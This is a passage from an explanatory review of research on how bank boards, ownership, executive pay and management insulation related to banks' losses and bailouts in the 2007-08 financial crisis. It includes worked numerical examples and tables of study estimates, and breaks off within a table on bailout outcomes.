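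In research with Fahlenbrach and Prilmeier, Stulz also found that a large bank whose return was one percentage point lower in the 1998 financial crisis could be expected to have a return one point lower in the later crisis. Banks that did badly in both crises relied on funding that lenders could easily withdraw. People could therefore have known that some business models did badly in a crisis without foreseeing the fall in house prices.

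This persistence also raises doubt about whether the boards caused the losses. Beltratti and Stulz consider reverse causation implausible, since banks would not have chosen their boards in anticipation of the crisis. But a bank that had traded securities for many years might have adopted the board practices investors favoured and also been more exposed to a crisis, without the board causing the exposure. Controlling for capital, deposits, loans and past returns did not shrink the board effect, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. It also means those measures do not explain how the boards made their banks more vulnerable.

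### Measures of risk in 2006

A direct test of the risk-taking explanation is whether shareholder-friendly banks already looked riskier before the crisis. Stulz reports that they did by one measure, with a lower distance to default in 2006. The published abstract claims only that these banks "were not less risky before the crisis".

Distance to default was a poor guide to how banks would perform in the crisis. The banks that did better had a lower distance to default in 2006, and more of the independent share-price movement that analysts treat as a sign of risk. Their shares were as sensitive to the general market and to property prices as those of other banks. The clearest warning was in the banks' accounts, where the better performers' ratio of tangible equity, which leaves out assets such as goodwill, was 50 per cent higher than that of the worst performers.

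So the measure that made shareholder-friendly banks look riskier would have wrongly predicted which banks the crisis would hurt. The boards of shareholder-friendly banks may have accepted more of the risk that investors recognised, but it is doubtful that this risk caused the banks' losses. Market measures can't capture dangers that investors have missed, and in 2006 investors had missed many of them.

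Credit Suisse shows how much a judgement about a bank can depend on which crisis is examined. By January 2008 it had reported about 1 billion dollars in losses on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), while its Swiss rival UBS had reported 13.5 billion. Fifteen years later Credit Suisse needed rescuing, and UBS bought it. An analysis published by ECGI (2026), a corporate governance research institute, attributes Credit Suisse's decline to a board focused on shareholder value that kept choosing riskier strategies even though regulators repeatedly intervened.

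### Independent directors and institutional investors

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, looked for the reasons behind such results. They studied 177 banks, 100 insurers and 19 brokerages in 30 countries, each with more than 10 billion dollars in assets. Most of these 296 firms were American or European. The study measured share returns from January 2007 to September 2008, stopping just before the largest government rescues.

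They used three separate measures from December 2006 instead of an index. The first was the percentage of directors who were not full-time employees of the firm. They called these directors independent, although the directors could still have other ties to management. The second was the percentage of shares held by institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds. The third was whether any shareholder had more than 10 per cent of the votes. Institutional investors are closer to the theory's diversified owner than the large shareholders in Laeven and Levine's data are.

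Erkens and his co-authors compared firms in the same country and line of business. The average return in the sample was −29 per cent. Having 10 percentage points more independent directors on the board was associated with a return 4 points lower, and 10 percentage points more institutional ownership with a return about 3 points lower. Institutional ownership varied much more between firms, so a one-standard-deviation increase in it implies a return about 9 points lower, compared with about 5 points for board independence.

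Firms with a large shareholder did no worse than others, as Beltratti and Stulz also found in 2009. This need not contradict Laeven and Levine, who studied risk in an earlier period. The slides for *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures During the Recent Financial Crisis* (2012) summarise Beltratti and Stulz's later work as finding more risk at banks with controlling shareholders, but a bank can take more risk without losing more in a particular crisis.

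#### Earlier risk-taking

Erkens and colleagues first tested whether these firms had taken more risk before the crisis. They measured risk by the volatility of weekly share returns from 2004 to 2006 and by an estimate from the rating company Moody's of the probability that each firm would default within a year. This estimate uses the same option model as distance to default.

Firms with more institutional ownership were riskier on both measures. A one-standard-deviation increase in institutional ownership was associated with a nearly 50 per cent higher default probability. For a typical firm, the probability would rise from about 0.04 per cent to 0.06 per cent a year. Both figures are tiny, which again shows how little danger investors saw in 2006.

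This result is the closest match in either study to the theory that diversified shareholders want more risk. But the institutions may have bought into firms that were already risky, and some of the measured volatility occurred before the date of the ownership data.

Board independence had no significant relationship with either measure of risk, so its association with lower returns must have some other explanation.

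#### New shares during the crisis

Erkens and his co-authors propose, as an explanation, that independent directors pressed their firms to sell new shares during the crisis. Selling shares brings in capital and makes failure less likely, but existing shareholders can lose even if the firm gets a fair price. Suppose the bank with 92 in debt has already suffered losses, and its assets will end up worth either 100 or 84, with equal probability. On average, the shares are worth 4 and the debt is worth 88. If the board now sells new shares for 4 in cash, the assets will end up worth 104 or 88, so all the shares together are worth 6 and the debt is worth 90. New investors will pay 4 only for shares worth 4, so the old shareholders' stake falls from 4 to 2, and the creditors gain the 2 they lose.

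The researchers found signs of such a transfer. In the three days around the announcement of a share sale, the firm's share price fell by about 2.3 per cent more than the world market. The price of insurance against the firm's default also fell, by 0.04 percentage points of the debt insured. News that a firm needs capital should normally worry its creditors, so the fall in the insurance price suggests that the extra safety outweighed the bad news.

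Of the 296 firms, 57 raised equity, and those with more independent boards raised more. When the researchers left these 57 firms out, the relationship between board independence and returns shrank by almost three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The relationship between institutional ownership and returns stayed the same. The first result is less conclusive because the sample was smaller, but it fits the other evidence.

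The share sales may also have helped firms survive. Erkens and his co-authors matched each of the 57 firms with one that had done equally badly until then but had not raised equity. By September 2008, 2 per cent of the firms that raised equity had left the stock exchange, compared with 11 per cent of the others. But the difference is about five firms, and a firm can leave the exchange because it was taken over, not only because it failed. Later share returns were similar in the two groups.

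Beltratti and Stulz attribute the losses under shareholder-friendly boards to risks taken before the crisis, while Erkens and his co-authors attribute the losses under independent boards to share sales during it, which were a costly precaution. Both could be right, because independence is only one part of the 25-item board index. But in Beltratti and Stulz's small sample of 41 banks, the index had no significant relationship with capital raising, which suggests that share sales do not explain their result.

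### Shareholders' losses and harm to the public

The share sales show why a fall in a bank's share price is a poor measure of harm to others. In the example, the old shareholders lost half their investment because the board made the bank safer for its creditors. If those creditors were insured depositors, the gain would go to the deposit insurer.

Share returns also stop measuring a bank's further losses once its shareholders have nothing left. If the assets of a bank with 92 in debt fall from 100 to 90, its shareholders lose their entire 8 and the insurer loses 2. If the assets fall to 60, the shareholders lose the same 8, but the insurer loses 32. The share return is −100 per cent in both cases. A rescue can also distort the measure, because public money may keep up the price of shares that would otherwise be worthless. The period Beltratti and Stulz study runs to December 2008, so it includes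 the first months of the rescues.

Low returns are still useful evidence when they reflect earlier gambles, because those gambles also endanger creditors. But a researcher studying public harm needs to measure another outcome as well. *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures During the Recent Financial Crisis* argues for studying actual default instead of share returns or z-scores. Default, however, does not show how much a failure cost or who paid for it.

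Beltratti and Stulz's published article includes one outcome that matters to people outside the bank, which is that banks with shareholder-friendly boards reduced their lending more during the crisis. This may have hurt firms and households that depended on those loans, although a bank might also cut lending because its customers want to borrow less.

### Independence and financial expertise at American banks

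Government aid is another possible sign that a bank was in trouble, though an imperfect one, because a bank might take the money as a precaution, much as it might sell new shares. Beltratti and Stulz cite Adams's *Governance and the Financial Crisis*, which found that boards were more independent at banks that received money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the Treasury's 2008 rescue fund.

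Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?*, also found that firms with more independent boards were more likely to receive TARP money. They studied between 193 and 322 American banks, savings institutions and investment banks a year from 2003 to 2008, all with more than $1 billion in assets. Before the crisis, however, firms with more independent boards had less volatile shares. The relationship between board independence and losses in the crisis varied between versions of the test.

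Minton and her co-authors point out that independent directors may serve regulators and depositors as well as shareholders. That would explain why independent directors were associated with lower risk in the United States, and why independent boards in Erkens's sample sold new shares at existing shareholders' expense. The proportion of independent directors is therefore a doubtful measure of shareholder power at banks, and its link with poor returns gives little support to the claim that powerful shareholders cause banks to take more risk.

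The evidence on financial expertise fits the claim better. Many critics thought bank directors had failed because they didn't understand finance. On average, only about a quarter of independent directors were financial experts, which Minton and colleagues defined as people who worked in a financial institution, held a finance post elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. Roughly a quarter of the firms had no such expert among their independent directors, and JPMorgan Chase had two among twelve.

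Firms with more experts on the board had more volatile shares before the crisis, and among large banks they also held less capital. Their shares did better in 2006 and worse in 2007 and 2008. One explanation is that experts understood how much shareholders could gain from risks that the government partly insured. In the full sample, the link with losses disappeared once the researchers controlled for property lending, mortgage securities and deposit funding. The link remained among the larger banks, where directors had more reason to expect a rescue.

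A bank that planned to enter riskier businesses may also have recruited directors who understood them. Minton and her co-authors accept that they cannot rule this out. They add that Fernandes and Fich, who measured expertise by directors' years of banking experience, reached very different results. The evidence shows that financial experts do not automatically make a bank safer, but it does not show that they make it riskier.

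Directors who represent shareholders do not always favour risk either. Barry, Lepetit and colleagues (2021), in *Implications for Bank Risk When Directors Are Related to Minority Shareholders*, studied European banks with a controlling shareholder from 2003 to 2017 and found lower risk where some directors had ties to minority shareholders. Minority shareholders at such banks may need protection from the controlling owner more than they need a manager who takes more risk.

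### Strong risk officers

Good governance can also mean effective control of risk inside the bank. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) studied the officers and committees responsible for risk control at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. They collected information by hand on how each company organised its risk management, and combined it into an index of how strong and independent that risk management was.

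Companies with a high score in 2006 held fewer mortgage-backed securities issued without a government-sponsored guarantor, and had less downside risk (exposure to large falls in value) in 2007 and 2008. The 2013 published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* adds that these companies had fewer bad loans and better share returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was followed by higher profits and a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

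This evidence is stronger than the evidence on boards in one respect, because Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same companies over several years and could compare each company with itself at other times. Permanent differences between cautious and adventurous banks therefore cannot explain the result. They also controlled for corporate governance and for how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance, so their index measures something other than these two factors. But a new, more cautious management could still have strengthened the risk department and cut risk at the same time.

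A bank can have both a strong risk officer and a shareholder-friendly board. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of this research, distinguishes choosing how much risk to take, which is largely a matter of governance, from measuring that risk and keeping it within limits. A powerful risk officer can stop traders from taking more risk than the board has approved. But if the board has approved a high level because shareholders stand to gain from it, the officer's job is to keep the bank at that level, even if creditors and taxpayers would prefer a lower one.

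## Chief executives' shares, options and bonuses at US banks

A board can also influence a bank's risk through how it pays the chief executive. After the crisis many officials, including the US Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, said boards had set pay badly. Critics thought executives had served themselves at their shareholders' expense. They wanted pay to follow long-term performance more closely and shareholders to vote on it. Congress included such a vote, known as "say on pay", in the Dodd-Frank Act. But if shareholders gain from risk, executives who think more like shareholders may take more risk.

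### Measuring a chief executive's incentives

Suppose a chief executive owns one million shares in a bank, priced at $40 each, and 200,000 options to buy more shares at $40 over the next few years. Each option is worth about $8 and gains about 60 cents when the share price rises by a dollar.

The dollar incentive is the change in a chief executive's wealth when the share price rises by 1 per cent. Here that rise is 40 cents, which adds $400,000 to the value of the shares and $48,000 to the value of the options (200,000 × 0.60 × $0.40), so the dollar incentive is $448,000.

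Volatility sensitivity is how much the chief executive's wealth changes when the share price becomes more volatile. If annual volatility rises from 20 to 21 per cent, each option might gain 30 cents, so the 200,000 options would gain $60,000. Researchers usually assume that the shares gain nothing from volatility.

A plan that raised volatility from 20 to 30 per cent would add about $600,000 to the value of the options. If the plan also lowered the share price by 2 per cent, the executive would lose about $900,000 and would have no reason to want it. Options reward risk, but an executive who also owns many shares cares more about the share price than about volatility.

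### Larger stakes and larger losses at 95 banks

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) uses data on the pay and holdings of chief executives at 95 American banks at the end of 2006, from regional lenders to investment banks such as Goldman Sachs. The median chief executive had a dollar incentive of about $468,000 and a volatility sensitivity of about $53,000, close to the figures in the example.

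The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, and half of the group held at least eight times their pay for the year. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held $1,062 million, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million. A fall in the share price could easily cost any of these executives more than a year's pay.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared the holdings with each bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008, controlling for the bank's size, its 2006 share return and its ratio of book value to market value. A dollar incentive one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. They measured dollar incentives on a logarithmic scale, where one standard deviation is about a 4.7-fold difference. Twice the dollar incentive corresponds to a return about 4 points lower.

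The same difference in dollar incentives was also associated with a return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' equity) that was 10.5 percentage points lower over the five quarters to September 2008.

The estimate for share returns was significant only at the 10 per cent level. In a version that controlled for Tier 1 capital and left out the investment banks, it grew to about 12 points and was significant at the 5 per cent level. The very large stakes of Cayne and Fuld therefore cannot explain the result.

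The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned had no significant relationship with share returns. This is puzzling, because at two banks of equal market value, the executive with the larger dollar incentive also owns the larger percentage. The likely reason is that Fahlenbrach and Stulz combined each measure with a different measure of options. When they used the dollar incentive, they held volatility sensitivity in dollars fixed, so they compared executives who had more shares but not more options. When they used percentage ownership, they held volatility sensitivity fixed as a proportion of the executive's holdings, so executives with more shares also had more options.

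The coefficients fit this explanation. In the dollar version, they are −0.062 for the dollar incentive and +0.025 for volatility sensitivity, which add up to −0.037, close to the −0.036 for ownership in the percentage version. The link with losses is therefore clearer for shares alone than for shares and options together.

Volatility sensitivity did not predict worse share returns or profits. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary had lower returns in a simple comparison, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the bank's market value and its ratio of book value to market value. The holdings of the next four best-paid executives did not predict results either.

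Banks with more capital again did better, with share returns about 4 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of Tier 1 capital. Banks with a low market value relative to book value did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these banks may have taken more risk because they had less franchise value to lose.

### Did the executives see the crash coming?

Fahlenbrach and Stulz think that chief executives with large stakes took risks that looked profitable for shareholders, and were surprised by the results. If the executives had known the risks were bad for shareholders, one would expect them to have sold their own shares in time.

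In most quarters of 2007 and 2008, chief executives sold about 2 per cent of their shares, and new awards roughly replaced what they sold. Fahlenbrach and Stulz estimated losses on shares for 80 chief executives, more than three-quarters of whom had reported no sales. The average loss was $31.5 million and the median was $5.1 million. The executives also lost heavily on options. The researchers looked for contracts that would have protected executives against a fall in the share price, and found none.

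In a summary of an earlier draft of *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, Stulz concludes that a conflict of interest between chief executives and shareholders is an implausible cause of the crisis. The evidence does count strongly against the idea that executives foresaw the crash and left shareholders to bear the losses.

But executives who were surprised by the crash could still have gambled knowingly, because someone who accepts a 1-in-20 chance of ruin each year does not expect to be ruined in any particular year. Risk-shifting also does not require executives to sell early. In the example with two plans, an executive's shares are worth more on average under the risky plan, even if the executive keeps them to the end. Executives who kept their shares may have served their shareholders faithfully at the expense of creditors and the deposit insurer.

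Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that maximising shareholder wealth could conflict with financial stability. They cite a 1995 study by Crawford, Ezzell and Miles, who found that after deregulation, chief executives' pay became more closely tied to performance, especially at banks with little capital. Crawford and his co-authors attributed this to deposit insurance whose price did not reflect each bank's risk.

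### What the executives had already taken out

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected that counting only the losses in the crash left out what executives had received earlier. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and compared the total with what those executives held at the start.

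The table gives their estimates in millions of dollars, at January 2009 prices. Net share sales are the proceeds minus what the executives spent buying shares and exercising options. The last line is the total minus the starting holdings.

| | Bear Stearns, top five | Cayne alone | Lehman, top five | Fuld alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 88 | 164 | 62 |
| Net share sales | 1,106 | 289 | 850 | 461 |
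| Value left after the collapse | 29 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 388 | 1,014 | 523 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 360 | 601 | 301 |
| Net gain | 664 | 28 | 413 | 222 |

Both groups made large net gains, while shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. The estimates of these gains are conservative, because Bebchuk and his co-authors counted bonuses as zero in years when a firm did not have to disclose them.

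At Bear Stearns, Cayne roughly broke even, and the other four executives made nearly all of the group's net gain. Cayne sold 2.7 million shares from 2000 to 2007 and still had 5.7 million in 2008. The three colleagues with complete records sold 5.4 million and kept 1.1 million. Fuld sold 12.4 million Lehman shares and kept 10.9 million.

Bebchuk and his co-authors argue that these pay arrangements rewarded short-term results. Neither firm required executives to return earlier bonuses after the collapse. Both made executives wait about five years before selling shares awarded as pay, but most of these executives had served long enough that they could sell an older award each year. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise once the share price passed certain levels, which usually happened within a year. An executive in this position can gain from a strategy that raises profits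 now but makes a later collapse more likely.

The size of the net gain is weak evidence of such an incentive. Money that Fuld had already taken out was safe whatever Lehman did next, so it gave him no direct reason to gamble, although wealth may make people less afraid of losses. The incentive depends on how soon executives could sell the rest of their holdings, and how much they would lose if the bank collapsed first. At the end of 2006, Fuld could still lose more than $900 million.

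Bebchuk and his co-authors accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, and say that their figures do not establish that pay changed any decision. They studied only two firms, both of which collapsed, so their figures cannot show whether executives at safer banks took out less money.

### Share sales at 14 large firms

Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, extend the argument to the chief executives of 14 large financial firms. They describe a trading strategy with six equally likely results each year. Five are profits of $500 million and the sixth is a loss of $5 billion, so the strategy loses about $417 million a year on average. Investors wrongly believe the worst result is a loss of only $1 billion, which would make the average a profit of $250 million. The share price therefore rises when the bank adopts the strategy, and a chief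 executive who knows the truth can sell shares during the good years.

This strategy harms shareholders, whereas risk-shifting benefits them at the expense of creditors and the insurer. If a reform gave well-informed shareholders more power, they would stop the chief executive Bhagat and Bolton describe, but they might encourage one who shifted risk to the insurer.

From 2000 to 2008, the chief executives of the 14 firms bought $36 million of their own firms' shares on the open market and sold $3,467 million. Bhagat and Bolton subtracted the cost of purchases and option exercises from the sale proceeds, added salaries and bonuses, and compared the result with the executives' losses on their shares in 2008. They repeated the calculation for shorter periods. The figures are in millions of dollars.

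| Period | Cash from share trades, salaries and bonuses | Loss on shares in 2008 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | 2,662 | 2,013 | +649 |
| 2002–2008 | 2,065 | 2,013 | +52 |
| 2004–2008 | 1,601 | 2,013 | −412 |

Bhagat and Bolton take a positive difference as evidence that executives knowingly took bad risks, but whether the difference is positive depends on the starting year. The boom in risky mortgages peaked in the middle of the decade, so there is no obvious reason to start in 2000 rather than 2004.

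Whether an executive gained or lost overall also depends on the method. Bhagat and Bolton find that Fuld lost $311 million on balance from 2000 to 2008, while Bebchuk and his co-authors find that he gained $222 million. Suppose an executive starts with shares worth 30 and sells some for 50 over the years. The remaining shares rise to 80 and then become worthless. Bebchuk's method subtracts the starting value of 30 from the 50 in cash and gives a gain of 20. Bhagat and Bolton's method subtracts the final loss of 80 from the same 50 and gives a loss of 30. Both calculations are correct, but we can't infer from either what the executive knew or intended.

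Bhagat and Bolton's comparison with other banks is more informative. From 2000 to 2008, the median chief executive of the 14 firms made net sales worth 59.7 per cent of the value of their holdings in 2000. The figure was 17.6 per cent at 49 banks that later received TARP money and 4.0 per cent at 37 banks that received none. Shareholders also earned better returns at the banks that received no TARP money.

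However, Bhagat and Bolton chose the 14 firms for their part in the crisis, and these firms were much larger than the other banks. If large firms award more shares as pay, their executives will have more to sell, whatever they expect to happen to the share price. Bhagat and Bolton note that executives have ordinary reasons to sell, because much of their wealth is in one company and they receive part of their pay in shares.

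Their records also show that in 2007 Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, filed more than 30 reports of exercising 70,000 options and immediately selling the shares, and another 30 for 46,000 options each. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's estimates of losses leave out such sales, so some executives took out more money just before the crash than those estimates suggest.

### Riskier firms may have to pay more

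The evidence so far concerns losses and cash, not the risks that banks took beforehand. In *Yesterday's Heroes*, Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) studied risk directly at American banks, investment banks and insurers from 1992 to 2008. They averaged the pay of the top five executives at each firm and adjusted it for the firm's size and line of business. They measured risk by the volatility of the firm's shares and by beta, the sensitivity of those shares to market movements.

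Riskier firms paid more. Pay was roughly 18 per cent higher at firms whose beta in an earlier year was one standard deviation higher. The researchers ranked firms each year from 1, for the lowest adjusted pay, to 5, for the highest. Bear Stearns and Countrywide both averaged 4.9, compared with 2.2 for JPMorgan Chase and 1.8 for Bank of America.

It would be easy to conclude that high pay had led executives to take risks. Cheng and his co-authors propose that causation could run the other way. Most people dislike uncertain pay, and an executive who owns part of a volatile firm bears more uncertainty than one who owns the same part of a stable firm. The volatile firm must therefore offer more to attract the same person. In their model, total expected pay is

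T = ū + c(a) + (γ/2) × β² × σ²

Here ū is what the executive could earn elsewhere, c(a) is compensation for effort, γ is the executive's dislike of risk, β is the fraction of the firm the executive owns, and σ is the standard deviation of the firm's results. The last term is the extra pay for bearing risk. If one bank has to pay $500,000 for this, a bank with twice the standard deviation has to pay $2 million for the same ownership, because the term is proportional to σ squared.

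To test this explanation, the researchers measured the risk of 260 firms in the first year their shares traded, which was 1987 on average. Firms that were risky then tended to pay more later, and pay in 2005, for example, cannot have made a firm's shares volatile in 1987.

This makes reverse causation credible, but the more familiar explanation, that pay encourages risk-taking, remains possible. A firm's pay practices also last for many years, so a firm that was risky in 1987 may already have been paying its executives to take risks. The test rules out recent pay as the original source of a firm's risk, but pay may still have helped to keep the firm risky.

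Cheng and his co-authors found no relationship between a firm's risk and either the percentage of the firm that its top executives owned or the dollar value of their shares and options. In a working paper, Cheng and colleagues also measured each firm's exposure to an index of subprime mortgage securities. Firms with more exposure paid their executives more, but those executives did not own a larger percentage of the firm.

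These findings weaken the case that large stakes led executives to take more risk. If they had, those executives' firms should have looked riskier before the crisis. The firms may still have been taking risks that neither the share price nor the subprime index reflected. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz's link between stakes and losses comes from a single crisis and is estimated with only moderate precision.

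The firms with high risk and high pay also had more institutional investors among their shareholders, as Erkens and his co-authors found for risk in their international sample. Takeover defences and the independence of directors were unrelated to pay or risk. Cheng and his co-authors conclude that shareholders wanted high-risk strategies and paid executives to carry them out. Cheng said in *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, an article from Tuck, the business school where he taught, that the team had doubted from the start that giving shareholders a greater say on pay would prevent another crisis.

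That conclusion depends partly on why the risky firms seemed productive. Cheng and his co-authors report that these firms earned higher returns on assets, which would explain why investors gave their executives such strong incentives. But a firm that sells insurance against rare disasters also reports high profits until one happens. Some of the higher returns may have been payment for taking risks that had not yet led to losses.

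### Options and riskier business

Options are more clearly connected with what banks did before the crisis. DeYoung, Peng and Yan examined banks from 1994 to 2006 and found that they made riskier business choices when their chief executives had greater volatility sensitivity, according to *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis* (Luo and Song, 2012). Mehran and Rosenberg found that banks that granted more options had more volatile assets but also borrowed less. Lower borrowing makes a bank safer, so riskier assets alone don't show that options made these banks more likely to fail.

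Luo and Song's study covers 242 listed banks from 1993 to 2011. Chief executives with more options ran riskier banks, which made riskier loans and used new financial products more, but did not earn higher profits or share returns. In the crisis, these banks took more risk, performed worse and were more likely to fail.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how sensitive the options were to volatility, while Luo and Song measured their dollar value, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. An option becomes less sensitive to volatility once the share price is far above the price at which the executive can buy, and it then behaves much like a share. At the end of 2006 only 12 per cent of the options in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had a purchase price above the share price. Executives with valuable options may therefore have had a large stake in the share price rather than a strong incentive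 to increase volatility.

Luo and Song found that the link with poor results came entirely from options executives could already exercise. They take this as support for making executives wait longer to exercise their options. But old options are worth most at banks whose shares have risen furthest, and those banks may have taken the most risk during the boom for other reasons. Luo and Song also found no relationship between chief executives' shareholdings and risk or results, which is another reason to doubt the link between large stakes and losses.

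Volatility sensitivity also leaves out part of a bank executive's incentive to take risk. Researchers usually calculate it from options alone, because volatility adds little to the value of shares in a typical company. Fahlenbrach and Stulz accept that this may not hold for banks, because banks borrow so much. An executive who holds shares but no options can still gain from riskier assets. Luo and Song report that Chesney and co-authors built a measure based on the volatility of a bank's assets instead of its shares. That measure predicted write-downs in the crisis, but the usual one did not. So Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result for options does not rule out risk-shifting.

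### What "equity-heavy pay" can mean

The evidence differs for the two main parts of equity-heavy pay, shares and options. A chief executive's large shareholding did not make an American bank safer in the crisis. If anything, banks whose chief executives had the most to lose did worse, although it is doubtful that the shareholdings caused the risk. The case against options is somewhat stronger because several studies connect them with riskier business before the crisis, but their connection with losses in the crisis depends on the measure used.

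Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks paid about 40 per cent of the annual bonus in shares or options. The size of a chief executive's cash bonus did not predict losses. However, their study covered only the five best-paid executives at each bank, and the Federal Reserve was also worried about bonuses for traders and mortgage officers, who could commit a bank to bad loans or trades.

The timing of executives' share sales also matters. Bhagat and Bolton recommend paying bonuses only in shares and options that executives must keep until two to four years after they leave. This would have stopped Fuld from selling 12.4 million shares before Lehman failed, and it would give executives a strong reason to avoid risks that harm long-term shareholders. It would do little about losses that fall on creditors and taxpayers, because executives lose nothing more once their shares are worthless. Bhagat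 and Bolton therefore also want banks to fund themselves with much more equity.

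## US banks whose shareholders could quickly replace the board

Shareholders can also influence a chief executive by threatening to replace the board, and the threat is stronger if they can do it quickly. Management insulation is legal protection that makes replacing the board slow or hard.

Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues (2021), in *Management insulation and bank failures*, measured how hard it was for shareholders to replace the board at 276 US bank holding companies. The banks where it was hardest were less likely to receive government capital in 2008 and 2009. An earlier working paper, *Shareholder Empowerment and Bank Bailouts* (Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues, 2012), describes the measure in more detail and includes further tests.

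### How long it takes to replace a board

Many American companies have a staggered board, on which directors serve three-year terms and shareholders elect only a third of them each year. How well a staggered board protects managers depends on the company's other rules, although researchers often treat it as a sign of strong protection.

Suppose two banks each have a staggered board of twelve directors, with four seats up for election every year. At both banks, shareholders can remove a director early only for a good reason, such as misconduct. The first bank's charter, its founding document, requires the staggered terms and limits the board to twelve seats. Shareholders cannot amend a charter without the board's agreement. A group with a majority of the votes would therefore need two annual meetings to gain control, winning four seats at each.

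The second bank's charter allows up to 25 directors, and its shareholders can call a special meeting, enlarge the board and fill the new seats. The same group could therefore add 13 directors almost at once and outvote the existing 12. If the charter allowed only 21 directors, the group could add just nine at a special meeting. It would have to wait until the next annual meeting for a majority, when it could fill those nine seats and the four up for election, for a total of 13.

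Shareholders at some companies can also get around a staggered board by removing directors without giving a reason. Other companies put the staggered terms in their bylaws, which shareholders can often amend without the board's approval. Amending the bylaws may not be enough, because directors already in office normally serve out their terms unless shareholders can also remove them.

Ferreira and his co-authors scored each bank from 1 to 6 by how long a majority of shareholders would need to gain control of the board. At banks with a score of 1 or 2, shareholders could take control almost at once. At 3 or 4 they would have to wait for the next annual meeting, and at 5 or 6 they would need two annual meetings, or about two years. The higher score in each pair is for banks that require long notice before shareholders can nominate a director. In the example, the first bank would score 5 or 6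 and the second 1 or 2.

Earlier indices count how many protective rules a company has, out of 24 for the G-index and six for the E-index. Both would count the second bank's staggered board as protection, although shareholders could get around it in weeks. In 2003, 77 per cent of the 276 banks had staggered boards, but only about 38 per cent scored 5 or 6, so shareholders could have taken control of roughly half of the staggered boards within a year.

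The researchers scored each bank by reading its charter and bylaws alongside the company law of its state, because state laws differ and companies can opt out of many of the rules. Some rules are binding, such as California's, which gives shareholders a right to call meetings that a company cannot take away. Only 21 per cent of the banks were Delaware companies, compared with 68 per cent of the non-bank companies in a broad share index, even though many legal scholars treat Delaware law as the American standard. The researchers left out takeover defences because regulation and opaque accounts already protect banks from most hostile takeovers.

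### Fewer bailouts at insulated banks

The study's outcome measure was whether a bank received money from the Capital Purchase Program, the part of TARP through which the Treasury bought preferred shares in banks. About 56 per cent of the banks did. The study compared banks by their scores in 2003, well before the crisis could have led anyone to change a charter.

Among banks with scores of 5 or 6, 41 per cent received government capital, compared with 63 per cent of the others. But these insulated banks were also smaller, with average assets of about $7 billion against $35 billion, and larger banks were more likely to receive capital. After controls for size and leverage, the difference was 18 percentage points, the lowest of the main estimates. It rose to 22 points with further controls for state of incorporation, large shareholders, acquisitions, executive pay, and directors' independence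 and banking experience.

An 18-point difference is large, but the reported statistics imply a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from about 2 to 34 points. The relationship also did not strengthen steadily along the scale. Most of it came from the contrast between banks scoring 3 or 4 and those scoring 5 or 6. If shareholder pressure were driving the result, one might expect the banks whose boards shareholders could replace at once to stand out more.

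The older measures did not predict bailouts. With controls for size and leverage, banks with staggered boards were about as likely to receive capital as other banks. Banks with a high E-index were 9 percentage points less likely to receive it, but the estimate was not statistically significant. Ferreira and his co-authors argue that these measures count too many poorly protected managers as insulated. That is plausible, because many staggered boards were easy to get around, but the finding still depends on one index that the researchers designed themselves.

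A second test used changes in the scores between 2003 and 2006. A bank whose score rose by one point was about 13 percentage points less likely to receive capital later. Permanent differences between banks cannot easily explain this result. However, banks rarely change these rules, and the sample had only 23 decreases and 21 increases over those years. A bank might also change its strategy at the same time as its charter, which could explain the result.

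They also checked whether activist investors treated the insulated banks differently. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company must file a Schedule 13D form, unless they do not intend to influence control of the company. The most insulated banks were 16 to 19 percentage points less likely to be the subject of such a filing between 2003 and 2007. This supports using the index to measure exposure to shareholder pressure, but it does not show that the activists wanted more risk. They might have wanted the bank to cut its costs or find a buyer.

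### Bailouts as a sign of weakness

The Capital Purchase Program was open to sound banks, and regulators considered a bank's strength before approving its application, so some very weak banks got nothing. Some of the largest banks may have had little choice but to accept. The capital was cheap but came with limits on executive pay.

This leaves at least three explanations for the main result. Insulated banks may have been stronger and needed less help. They may have been so weak that the government turned them down. Or their managers may have refused help that would have been good for shareholders, to protect their own pay.

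Ferreira and colleagues tested these explanations by changing the outcome they measured. The table gives their estimates of the difference in each outcome between banks with scores of 5 or 6 and other banks, using the same controls throughout.

| Outcome | Difference in percentage points | Banks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Received government capital | −27 | 248 |
| Received it or was too weak to get it | −35 | 248 |
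| Received it, was too weak to get it, or failed by 2010 | −33 | 246 |
| Applied for it | −12 (not significant) | 236 |
| Refused it after approval | +28 | 126 |

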